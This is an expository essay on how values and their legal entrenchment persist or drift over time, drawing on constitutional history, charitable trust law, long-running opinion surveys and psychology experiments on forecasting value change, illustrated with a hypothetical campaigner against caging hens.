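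The best-known modern example is Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. Garlicki and Roznai (2019) link it to the experience of the Weimar Republic. In 1933, after arresting or intimidating many of their opponents, the Nazis took dictatorial powers through a law that passed with the two-thirds majority needed for constitutional change. Article 79(3) therefore forbids amendments that affect the basic principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states. The ban does not cover the duty to protect animals, which parliament added to the Basic Law in 2002.

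German democracy has lasted, but it's hard to say how much the clause contributed. Germany also had prosperity, democratic allies and a widely respected constitutional court. No group hostile to democracy has come close to a two-thirds majority, so the clause has never been tested in the situation its drafters feared. It also depends on courts to enforce it. In 1970 the constitutional court upheld an amendment that let the authorities tap phones without review by ordinary courts, though three of its eight judges thought this violated the protected principles.

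Judges in other countries also often have to decide whether a constitutional amendment is itself constitutional. Hein collected 153 such decisions that European courts made between 1945 and 2016. Striking down an amendment can protect democracy from a party that wants to dismantle it, but it also lets a few judges overrule a very large majority.

Most clauses of this kind don't protect themselves from amendment, according to Roznai (2014), so in practice people can repeal the clause first and then amend whatever it protected. Portugal's 1976 constitution included a clause meant to put collective ownership of major industries beyond amendment. In 1989 parliament changed or removed several of the protected provisions, with little controversy, and the country then privatised widely.

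*Constitutional Handcuffs* distinguishes clauses meant to preserve existing arrangements from those meant to transform a society or reconcile former enemies. It argues that absolute entrenchment undermines the public participation that gives a constitution its meaning. That criticism is weaker when an entrenched clause protects participation itself, as part of Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does.

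#### The Corwin Amendment

An unamendable clause can protect bad values as well as good ones. In March 1861, the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment to win back the seven Southern states that had left the Union. It would have barred any future amendment that allowed Congress to abolish or interfere with slavery in the states. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that he had no objection to making this protection "express, and irrevocable". The Civil War began a few weeks later, only a few states ratified the proposal, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

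Slavery was already well entrenched without the Corwin Amendment, which would have protected it further. An amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states, and 15 of the 34 allowed slavery. If those 15 had stayed united, abolition by amendment would have needed 45 free states, in a union of 60. War broke that deadlock, so if the Corwin Amendment had kept the peace, slavery might have lasted for a long time. Many of the people who voted for the amendment disliked slavery and thought they were making a reasonable compromise.

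#### Prohibition

By contrast, Americans wrote a ban on making, selling and transporting alcohol into the Constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Nearly every state had ratified the ban, and Senator Morris Sheppard, one of its main backers, said in 1930 that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Thirteen of the 48 states could have blocked repeal, but it was ratified by December 1933, less than a year after Congress proposed it in February. Congress had sent it to specially elected state conventions rather than to the state legislatures, where supporters of the ban were strong.

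By then, many people had seen the law lead to smuggling and organised crime, and governments wanted the tax revenue from alcohol during the Depression. The large majorities needed for repeal did little to protect the ban once opinion had shifted so far.

Suppose 80% of people support the woman's ban and support falls by one point a year. Opponents could repeal an ordinary law after 30 years, when they became a majority. If the ban were entrenched so that repeal needed two thirds, they would have to wait about 47 years. Entrenchment would delay repeal by about 17 years but wouldn't prevent it. If support instead dipped to 40% during a food shortage and then recovered, entrenchment would save the ban, because the 60% opposed would fall short of two thirds. Entrenchment therefore works better against a temporary loss of support than against a lasting change in values.

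### Endowments and the cy-près doctrine

Private donors have more legal power to bind future generations than most voters do. In English and American law, a charitable trust can last forever, and trustees must use the money for the purpose the donor chose. If that purpose becomes impossible, illegal or impracticable, courts may apply the doctrine of cy-près (from the Norman French for "as near as possible") and choose a similar one.

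Francis Jackson, an abolitionist from Boston who died in 1861, left $10,000 to create public sentiment against slavery and $2,000 to help people who had escaped from it. His relatives disputed the will, and by the time the highest court of Massachusetts decided the case in 1867, slavery was illegal. The court directed the larger sum to educating freed people in the South and the smaller one to helping poor Black people in and around Boston. Jackson would quite possibly have approved. But which of his values the money could support depended partly on what the judges recognised as charity. He had also left money to campaign for women's rights, including the vote, and the court held that this bequest wasn't charitable, because its aim was to change the law.

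Courts can also enforce a donor's terms strictly. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left her fortune to help the needy and serve other charitable purposes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. The bequest was in oil shares worth about $10 million, which soon rose to several hundred million. The foundation managing it asked to spend some of the money in poorer places nearby, where it would do more good. In 1986 a court refused because the money could still be spent in Marin, even if inefficiently.

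Jackson's case suggests that a donor who states a broad aim is more likely to have it carried on sensibly, though other people will decide what it means. If the woman left her money "for the good of animals", her trustees might spend it on ending predation. Buck's case suggests that a donor who states a specific aim may get exactly that, even when the reasons for it have weakened. If the woman left her money to buy cages from farmers and destroy them, a court would have to find another use for it once the cages were gone.

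### When the words survive but the values change

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1868, guarantees everyone the "equal protection of the laws". In 1896 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could require separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers without violating this guarantee. In 1954 it ruled that racially segregated public schools did violate it, although the wording of the clause had not changed.

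Whether this counts as value drift depends on whose earlier values one has in mind. The Congress that proposed the amendment also funded segregated schools in Washington, so many of the amendment's supporters probably didn't share the value that the court read into it in 1954. Others, such as Senator Charles Sumner, who campaigned against segregated schools, would have been delighted. In their case, one could say that the value of equality lasted and people came to apply it better.

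Texts, institutions and values can come apart in other ways too:

| Case | Text | Institution | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| US equal protection clause, 1896–1954 | Unchanged | The same court | Judges went from accepting segregation to rejecting it in schools |
| Chile after 1990 | The dictatorship's 1980 constitution survived, with major amendments | Democracy replaced military rule | Much less authoritarian |
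| Dominican Republic after 1844 | 29 constitutions by 2006 | Authoritarian rule for most of the period | The rulers' outlook often outlasted the text |
| Jackson's bequest against slavery | The court set a new purpose | The fund carried on | Concern for Black Americans continued |

Elkins and colleagues, who describe the Chilean and Dominican cases, deliberately measured only the formal documents. The lifespans of those documents therefore can't show how long values last, and may underestimate or overestimate it.

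Vague wording helps a text survive because people with different values can all accept it. A drafter who opposes cages could write "the state shall protect animals from cruelty" instead of banning them. The clause might last for centuries, but later judges would decide whether it covered hens in barns or gazelles hunted by lions.

### Entrenching procedures instead of content

Many writers would rather entrench a fair way of making decisions and leave the decisions to later people. Kis summarises one reason, given by the law professor Stephen Holmes. A group can't decide anything together until it has settled on a procedure, and no decision would last if anyone who lost a vote could reopen the rules. A fixed procedure therefore lets later people make collective decisions they otherwise couldn't. Prohibition seems to support this approach. Most Americans came to see the ban as a mistake, and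 they used the amendment procedure to repeal it but kept the procedure.

Waldron replies that settling on a procedure isn't really precommitment, because it doesn't rule out any particular result. Kis disagrees, arguing that some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions, and that people choose between them partly to prevent the decisions a worse one would allow. Kis is defending constitutional limits, but his argument also makes the advice less neutral than it sounds, because people have to judge which decisions are good before they can say which procedure is better.

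A supermajority rule looks impartial but favours whatever is already law. If it is adopted the year after a ban on keeping hens in cages, it makes the ban harder to repeal, but if it is adopted the year before, it makes the ban harder to pass. The Corwin Amendment was in form a rule about who could decide, since it would have left slavery to each state, but it would have given no say to the four million people enslaved in those states. A long reflection would need rules about who takes part, and those would be open to the same objection.

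Keeping a procedure open also requires fixing some content. People can't correct mistakes by voting if the government can jail its critics or take away their votes, so even a constitution that protects only procedures will contain some firm moral commitments. The ban on slavery is one such commitment. It is as substantive as the ban on alcohol, but hardly anyone thinks Americans should have left it to ordinary majorities.

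The choice of procedure matters even more for animals, because they can't vote, sue or protest under any procedure. A procedure can still help them indirectly. In 2010 Germany's constitutional court struck down rules that allowed a new kind of small-group cage for hens, because the government hadn't properly consulted its animal welfare commission. The court didn't decide whether the cages were cruel, so the government could have consulted the commission and tried again, but it later decided to phase the cages out.

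## Surveys that follow values over decades

A constitutional ban on caging hens can survive a temporary loss of public support but not a lasting change in values, so someone who wants to protect hens would like to know which to expect. Pollsters have asked some of the same questions since the 1970s, long enough to see several trends rise and a few reverse. The lessons she can draw from the results depend on whom the pollsters asked.

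Most polls are repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters question a new sample of people each time. These show how overall opinion has changed, but not which people changed their minds. Researchers can learn more by grouping people by year of birth and following each group, or cohort, from one survey to the next. Only a panel, in which researchers re-interview the same people, shows whether individuals changed their minds. But some people drop out of panels, and others may think harder about a subject after being asked about it.

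### How opinion can shift when nobody changes their mind

In a hypothetical country, adults fall into six age groups of equal size, each spanning ten years. Support for a cage ban is 20% in the oldest group and rises by 10 percentage points with each younger group, reaching 70% in the youngest, so overall support is 45%. Ten years later, the oldest group has died and a new group has grown up in which 80% want the ban. Overall support is now 55%, even though no one has changed their mind.

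Sociologists call this cohort replacement. What happens next depends on the people who haven't grown up yet:

| Years from now | Support if all later newcomers are at 80% | Support if all later newcomers are at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 55% |
| 20 | 63% | 58% |
| 30 | 70% | 60% |
| 40 | 75% | 60% |
| 50 | 78% | 58% |
| 60 | 80% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, less supportive young adults start entering the population in year 20. Total support keeps rising until year 30 and doesn't fall until after year 40, so a campaigner who watched only the total would notice the reversal decades late.

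A gap between young and old doesn't prove that generational replacement is changing a society's values, because people may also change as they age. In many countries, older people put more weight on tradition and security than younger people do, and less on novelty and personal success. If ageing causes this difference, today's young will come to resemble today's old, and the values of society as a whole won't change.

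### Security in youth and priorities in later life

In 1971, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart made a forecast about the gap in values between older and younger West Europeans. A 1970 survey of six countries had asked people to choose between "materialist" goals, such as fighting rising prices and keeping order, and "post-materialist" ones, such as free speech and having more say in government. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25.

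*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) explains the gap with two hypotheses. The first is that people give priority to whatever is scarce, so those who lack food or safety care most about getting them. The second is that people's basic priorities largely reflect conditions before they reached adulthood. Together, the hypotheses predict that Europeans who grew up after the Second World War, when they could take survival for granted, would keep their post-materialist priorities as they aged and slowly replaced their elders.

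Over 35 years the cohorts didn't become more materialist as they aged. Recessions and inflation pushed all of them towards materialism, but only temporarily. In the early 1970s materialists outnumbered post-materialists four to one in the six countries, and by 2006 post-materialists were slightly more numerous. In the United States, materialists went from outnumbering post-materialists three to one to being outnumbered two to one.

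Inglehart considers cohort analysis conclusive, which is a little strong. Age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so the effects of the three can't be fully separated. Each cohort would also have stayed level if ageing made everyone slightly more materialist each year while changing conditions made them less so by the same amount. But his reading is simpler, and he published the forecast before he had the data to test it.

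The theory also explains why the trend slowed. Economic security stopped rising for most West Europeans, and by 2006 the two youngest cohorts were, if anything, slightly less post-materialist than the two before them. Inglehart expected the shift to end once the pre-war generations had died, unless security started to rise again. If concern for hens works the same way, the woman should watch how secure children feel at least as closely as how adults vote.

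Inglehart and Christian Welzel applied these ideas to the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. As the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains, they place countries on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values and reflects how important religion is. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free people are to plan their own lives. According to a description hosted by KTH, a Swedish university, these scales account for more than 70% of the differences between countries on ten indicators.

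As populations become richer, better educated and longer-lived, they tend to become more secular and self-expressive. But their positions relative to each other have changed very little. In *Value Change and the Persistence of Cultural Traditions*, Inglehart and Welzel (2012) conclude that development does transform cultures, as some theorists expected, but that old traditions also endure, as others expected.

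The World Values Survey calls the overall movement an "emancipatory moral progression". That description is a judgement as well as a finding, since it assumes more personal autonomy is better. Someone who values obedience and faith could see decline in the same map.

### Countries that moved apart

*World Value Drift*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes an analysis of answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries moved apart on 27 of the questions, the opposite of what we would expect if growing wealth pushed them all towards the same values.

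Countries diverged most on questions about personal freedom. The spread between their average answers grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

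Averaged over all the questions, time had only a small standardised effect, about 0.05, on how far a country's answers lay from the global median. Countries near each other also grew more alike, so values seem to have been clustering by region. Divergence isn't necessarily value drift, because countries can move apart through changes that their earlier citizens would have welcomed.

Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Hong Kong and Canada both roughly doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, so the gap between them grew by half. Strimling and colleagues could therefore find similar patterns of change across societies that were growing less alike.

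Some of the divergence may therefore be temporary. Suppose support for some freedom climbs from 20% to 80% over sixty years in two countries, but one starts thirty years after the other. The gap will grow to 30 points, stay there for thirty years and then close. In 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values moved apart between the first two decades but no further in the third. That fits late starters, but it would also fit lasting differences between countries. On the seven questions that divided countries most, average answers in Asia and Africa hardly changed in forty years, so if those continents are following the West, they had barely begun.

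The European Values Study has combined its survey with the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, according to its *new dataset versions*. Together, the two surveys reached more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey*. European fieldwork started in December 2025, as the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports. In the Netherlands, Mark Boukes's *World Value Survey* project has added a panel, with interviews in 2012, 2020 and 2026, which should show whether individuals' values changed.

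### Whether adults change their minds for good

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested two accounts of how adults' views change over time. In one, people update their views, and each new view becomes the starting point for the next. In the other, people have settled views and return to them after any temporary change.

The sociologists used the General Social Survey, which interviewed Americans three times over four years in panels between 2006 and 2014. For each of 183 questions, they estimated an equation of this form:

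expected third answer = *α* + *φ* × *β* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*) × *β* × (first answer)

Here *β* measures how consistent people's answers are, and *φ* measures the weight of the recent answer relative to the older one. If people have settled baselines, both earlier answers predict the next one equally well, and *φ* is 0.5. If people update, the second answer already contains the useful information from the first, and *φ* moves towards 1. For most questions, *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6.

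One example is a question about whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these were all temporary changes or mistakes, about half, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. That is evidence of a lasting change of mind in only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, even though this question showed more updating than most.

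About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. The lasting changes that did appear were often among younger adults, and on several questions, including whether most people can be trusted, they disappeared after age 30. Habits such as going to church lasted better than private opinions, perhaps because the people one meets there help keep the habit going.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reached a similar result with a different method. They preferred the settled model in 71% of 536 tests and the updating model in 16%. Only three items pointed to updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and keeping a gun at home.

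Four years is a short time in which to detect a change in values. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used panels that ran for up to 36 years and found lasting change on most of 428 measures. But the changes averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. Someone who started in the middle of the population and moved in one direction at that rate for fifty years would reach only about the 64th percentile.

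The dispute is therefore mostly about how much change counts as important. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues measured it on 609 items from five countries in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. They set aside passing fluctuations and split the remaining variation into lasting differences between people and lasting change within them. Change accounted for about 9% of this variation on a typical item and never more than 26%. On over 80% of items in the United States, change accounted for a smaller share among college graduates than among non-graduates.

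These studies could miss some kinds of change. In Kiley and Vaisey's equation, a shift that moves everybody by the same amount is absorbed into *α*. And someone who changed at 17 was already settled when the interviews began. Even so, the woman will probably think much the same about cages at eighty as she does now, though she can't infer from that what people born after her will think.

#### People who leave effective altruism

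In the effective altruism movement, "value drift" often means that a committed member loses interest. Evidence on how often this happens is thin, and some of it comes from members counting how many of their own acquaintances are still involved, which is a small, non-random sample.

Acquaintances who see that someone has stopped donating also can't easily tell whether that person's values changed. One member, Darius Meissner, distinguished value drift from "lifestyle drift", in which people keep their values but act on them less because their circumstances have changed. Donors who have children and take on a mortgage, for example, may give less even though their values are the same. Others may leave because they have come to think the movement is a poor way to help, which could reflect better information rather than different values.

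Even if many people leave the movement, that wouldn't contradict the panel studies. Many members are young adults, whose views are less settled, and taking part is a habit that depends partly on one's friends.

### Trends that stopped or turned

Acceptance of same-sex relationships is probably the most familiar example of a moral trend. Every year for decades, an American who approved of it could expect more people to agree with them. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows what happened next:

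| Share of US adults who say | First asked or earliest figure | Peak | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022 and 2023) | 65% |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022) | 62% |
| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | 46% (2021) | 46% (2021) | 38% |

Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.7 points a year between 1996 and 2022. Extending that trend to 2026 would have given a forecast of about 78%, which was 13 points too high, while a forecast of no change after 2022 would have been 6 points too high. Extending trends worked better on average than assuming no change in Strimling and colleagues' forecasts, but it can fail badly on a single issue.

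Comparing the latest figure with the highest one can exaggerate a fall, because the highest may be partly due to chance. But support for same-sex marriage stood at 71% for two years and then fell every year, and all three series show a decline. The fall was easy to overlook while it was small. In 2025, with support at 68%, Gallup still called it strong and steady, though it noted a widening gap between the parties.

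Most of the decline is among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Independents dropped six points to 67%, and Democrats stayed at 87%. Cohort replacement can't explain such a fast change. In the invented country above, only about 7% of adults would be replaced in four years, so replacement couldn't move opinion by more than 7 points even if everyone who died had supported same-sex marriage and every newcomer opposed it. Some supporters may have stopped calling themselves Republicans, but that wouldn't lower national support, which also fell. Replacement should have raised national support, because younger Americans are more supportive than older ones, so at least some people must have changed their minds.

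Kiley and Vaisey's results make this less surprising. Support for same-sex marriage and for legal marijuana both rose during their study. Many individuals changed their minds about same-sex marriage, at a time when Barack Obama and other leaders were coming out in favour of it, whereas support for legal marijuana grew mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Generational replacement shifts opinion slowly in either direction, but a trend that spreads because people change their minds may reverse within a few years. Gallup notes that the recent fall came as conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programmes. The timing doesn't prove that the campaigns caused the fall, but leaders' opposition could reduce acceptance if their support helped it grow.

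Other trends are nearly complete. In 1972, over 40% of American adults favoured a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later that opinion had become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. The woman would like views about hens to change in the same way. But without the question, the survey can't show whether the old opinion is becoming more common again.

### What the answers leave out

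Fifty years covers about two generations, far less than Schwitzgebel's comparison of cultures over centuries would need. A rise that lasts for most of those fifty years could be permanent or could later reverse.

What people are judging when they answer a survey question can also change, even if the wording stays the same. Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change in Americans' confidence in the executive branch than in anything else they measured, but only in the panel during which Obama replaced George W. Bush. People were judging a different government, and their standards may not have changed. When Gallup asked about same-sex marriage in 1996, no country allowed it, so respondents were judging a proposal, while many respondents today are judging their neighbours' marriages. Inglehart's materialists include people who want to fight rising prices, and more people will choose that goal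 when prices are rising, even if they care just as much about free speech as before.

Even survey questions about behaviour only record what people say they do. A shopper can tell a pollster that cages are cruel and then buy the cheapest eggs, and how hens live depends on which eggs people buy.

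## Experiments on how well people foresee changes in values

People who tell a pollster what they value today may also feel sure that they will keep valuing it. The woman who cares about hens feels this way, and she also expects other people to come to agree with her. Psychologists have tested both kinds of confidence, mostly over periods of about ten years.

### The end of history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Nearly all of them took part through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% of these were women.

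The researchers asked 2,717 people to rate how important ten values, such as success, security and pleasure, were to them. Some people also rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers then compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life, such as how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 and how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30. People looking forward expected less change than people looking back reported.

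| What people rated | Participants | Effect of looking forward instead of back |
|---|---|---|
| Core values | 2,717 | −0.46 |
| Preferences, such as favourite food | 7,130 | −0.19 |
| Personality | 7,519 | −0.14 |

These effects are standardised coefficients, and zero would mean that people looking forward predicted as much change as people looking back reported. Squaring the coefficients suggests that whether people looked forward or back accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in answers about values, but only about 2% for personality. The gap in values was smaller among older people, but was still −0.34 among those aged 50 or over.

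The researchers also asked 170 Americans about concerts. Some said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play next week. People seem willing to pay for tastes they may not keep. But nobody spent real money, and a band can get worse in ten years even if its fans' tastes stay the same.

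### Whether faulty memory explains the gap

The same gap would appear if people predicted the future well but exaggerated how much they had changed in the past. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, criticized the researchers for relying on people's memories instead of data on actual change.

Quoidbach and colleagues checked whether people were misremembering how much they had changed. They compared their results with a survey called Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), which had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the two sets of MIDUS answers scored 0.52. In the French sample, people's present personalities scored 0.51 against the ones they remembered and 0.65 against the ones they predicted. People therefore remembered about as much change as MIDUS had recorded, but predicted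 less. The questions about preferences also made memory errors less likely, since few people forget who their best friend was ten years ago.

The comparison with MIDUS is weaker than it looks. People answer the same question a little differently from one day to the next, so two interviews nine years apart will disagree somewhat even if nobody has changed. Someone who rates her present and past selves in one sitting avoids most of this noise. The true change in MIDUS may therefore be smaller than 0.52 suggests, in which case people did exaggerate how much they had changed. This is a serious possibility, because panel studies of opinions found that many changed answers were only temporary. The researchers also had no such comparison for values, where the gap was largest.

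The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which Berreby described on the website Big Think. A person can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose each of someone's five favourite things has an independent 30% chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet there is an 83% chance that at least one will change. If her concern for security is equally likely to rise or fall by two points, her best single forecast is no change, even though that forecast is certain to be wrong.

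The researchers had partly dealt with this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". People still expected less change than older people reported. This is good evidence of bias in how people think about themselves in general, but it doesn't show how much of the −0.46 for values is bias and how much is sensible guessing.

### What later tests found

The best way to test people's foresight is to record their predictions and check them later. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used data from 2,390 people in the MIDUS study who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years. Nine years later, average satisfaction had barely changed. Younger people had expected too much improvement and older people too much decline.

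Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that an average can hide a lot of individual change. The average height of all the lifts in a skyscraper stays about the same even though each lift keeps moving up and down. When the researchers ignored the direction of change, they found that people had changed more than predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, found the same in their own sample, where people predicted an average change of 0.82 points and experienced 0.97. But only 36% of people expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much.

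The illusion looks like a modest average tendency here, and day-to-day noise in the answers could explain part of it. Life satisfaction also isn't a value, since a woman can become much less happy and still care about hens as much as before.

Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, asked 934 people to rate their past, present and future values. Participants generally reported larger differences between past and present than between present and future, as in the French study. People under 35 also expected to care more about both helping others and gaining wealth and power, although these two groups of values tend to move in opposite directions when people's values actually change. Young people seem to expect to become more of nearly everything they admire, but nobody followed these participants to see whether their expectations came true.

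Some expectations of stability may be correct. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022) reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but expected no further change. Both views roughly match how these traits usually develop. This could explain part of the pattern Foad and colleagues found, but not the original result, because both groups in that comparison were judging the same decade of life.

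The most recent evidence also concerns personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. People rated personality traits among the most stable. But in eight panels with 166,971 members, average personality changed about as much as characteristics like self-esteem and life satisfaction, and sometimes more. The researchers asked about the population, so this doesn't show that people misjudge how much they themselves change. The finding may not apply to values either. Of the 32 characteristics they tracked, the importance of religion is probably the closest to a value, and it changed the least in total over the lifespan.

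### Expecting other people to come round

The future of a value depends less on what one person will think in ten years than on what everyone else will think. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) asked 254 Americans for their views on nine subjects, including abortion, climate change and mobile phones, and how they expected opinion to change. On every subject, most people expected others to move towards their own view, with shares ranging from 64% for liking professional basketball to 91% for supporting or opposing Donald Trump.

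People's predictions reflected both a shared sense of where opinion was going and a bias towards their own side. Of those who wanted legal abortion to be easier to get, 91% expected more Americans to favour easier access in twenty years, as did 47% of those who thought it should be harder to get.

In another experiment, Trump's supporters thought that 49% of the people taking the survey currently supported him and that 57% would in a year. His opponents estimated 37% and 29%. The two groups disagreed by 12 points about the present and 28 about the future. Because supporters expected a rise and opponents expected a fall, at least one group had to be wrong about the direction of change.

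The researchers also offered people a bonus that depended on how support for Trump changed, and an extra dollar for accurately estimating how large that bonus would be. People expected a larger bonus when it rewarded a change towards their own view. In a survey of four countries, the bias appeared in China, Japan and the United Kingdom but was not statistically significant in the Netherlands.

People who think their view is a matter of fact seem especially likely to expect others to adopt it. Researchers asked 277 people whether they preferred Apple or Android phones. Of those who wrote a few sentences about why a sensible person might share their preference, 85% expected their favourite to be more popular in five years, compared with 70% of those who wrote about why a sensible person might prefer the other system. If moral views work the same way, someone who thinks cruelty to hens is objectively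 wrong will probably be more confident that others will come to agree, whether or not they do.

This kind of confidence may also make people do less. In 2014 the Democratic Governors Association sent a fundraising email to 660,542 addresses on behalf of a candidate in Florida. Half the emails cited a poll showing Democrats ahead, and half cited one showing them behind. The emails showing Democrats ahead brought in 145 donations totaling $2,954.50, compared with 196 donations totaling $4,413 for the emails showing them behind.

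The difference in the number of donors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for a difference in the amount given is weaker. The emails also changed people's beliefs about only one election, and a candidate can win without anyone's values changing. People may also have a better reason to give when their candidate is behind. The experiment shows that good news can reduce effort, which should worry campaigners who expect values to shift their way without further work, but it doesn't show how often this happens with moral causes.

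### Believing that morality is getting worse

People are much more pessimistic when asked about morality in general. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions that pollsters had asked about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morality had declined, and respondents were as likely to say so in the 1950s as in the 2010s. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results. In a new survey, Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020.

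If people had really been getting worse for seventy years, their descriptions of each other should have got worse too. The researchers found 107 survey questions about current behaviour, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. About 4.5 million people answered them between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers.

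That figure is compatible with a fair amount of change. If the share of people answering "yes" to a question fell steadily from 60% to 50%, the year would explain only about 0.3% of the variation. A decline as steep as the one people perceive would probably have stood out more. The results are therefore strong evidence against a moral collapse but weaker evidence against a slow decline. They also concern everyday decency, so they provide little evidence about whether people's values on slavery or animals have improved.

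Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the present looks worse than the past because people hear more about bad behaviour than good, and because bad memories fade faster. This would explain two exceptions they found: people saw no decline in the decades before they were born, which they couldn't remember, and they thought the individuals they knew personally had become better.

A person can think morality is declining and still expect more people to share her opinions in the future, because these beliefs are about different things. The woman might think strangers have become ruder and also expect more of them to oppose cages. In the American polls, people often made exceptions for particular causes, with 59% saying the treatment of African Americans had improved and 50% saying the same of gay people. *The Improvement Default* (2023) similarly reports that people who received no information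 about equality assumed it had improved over the past twenty years. People may believe that moral causes tend to advance even as everyday manners get worse. But neither Rogers and colleagues nor Mastroianni and Gilbert asked the same people about both, so this is a guess.

### When change looks like the true self

People's values also affect whether they see a moral change as growth or loss. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two experiments from 2014 with a new sample of 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, including a deadbeat parent, and judged whether the new behaviour came from the person's "true self" or from what the person had learned from society. Participants were more likely to credit the true self when the change was morally good.

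Liberals were also more likely than conservatives to see the true self in a change towards liberal values, and the reverse was true for changes towards conservative values. The general tendency to see the true self in good changes was weaker than in the original experiments, but the political split was much stronger.

*Addiction, Identity, Morality* describes a theory that would explain this. On this theory, people assume everyone is good deep down, so someone who improves seems to have changed less than someone who gets worse. Other experiments suggest that people think moral character matters more to identity than memories do, as Parfit's young Russian felt about his ideals. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) discusses the objection that these experiments may only measure how similar someone seems to their former self, not whether people think the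 two are literally the same person.

If a farmer stops keeping his animals in cages, a woman may feel that his better nature has won. If her granddaughter decides to end predation, the woman may feel that she is losing the girl she knew, while the granddaughter may think she has finally become herself. None of these reactions is independent evidence about which change is good, because each depends on the values of the person who has it.

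There is less direct evidence about how people see changes in themselves. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people like their present values too much to want to imagine losing them, or that they find change hard to imagine and so conclude that it is unlikely. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019) considers whether British people believe they have already improved so much that they have little room left to do so. If any of these explanations is right, people could easily accept that they used to be wrong without expecting to change their minds again.

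### How much felt certainty is worth

Feeling sure that one will keep a value is useful evidence only if people who will keep it feel surer than people who won't. In an invented example, 70% of people will keep a certain value for ten years. Of those who will keep it, 80% feel sure of keeping it, and so do 70% of those who will lose it. Learning that someone feels sure then raises the chance that she will keep the value only from 70% to about 73%.

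None of these experiments measured those rates for values, so certainty may be a somewhat better or worse guide than the rates suggest. But the panel studies give the woman a better reason than her own certainty to expect that she will care about hens in ten years. Her confidence that other people will come to agree with her is less reliable, since people who disagree with her are probably confident too.

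Better forecasts would help anyone who wants to give weight to the values of their later selves, as Pettigrew proposes. Paul doubts that people can make such forecasts for the most transformative changes. Better forecasts also wouldn't show whether a change in values was for the worse.

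## The argument that advanced AI could make values permanent

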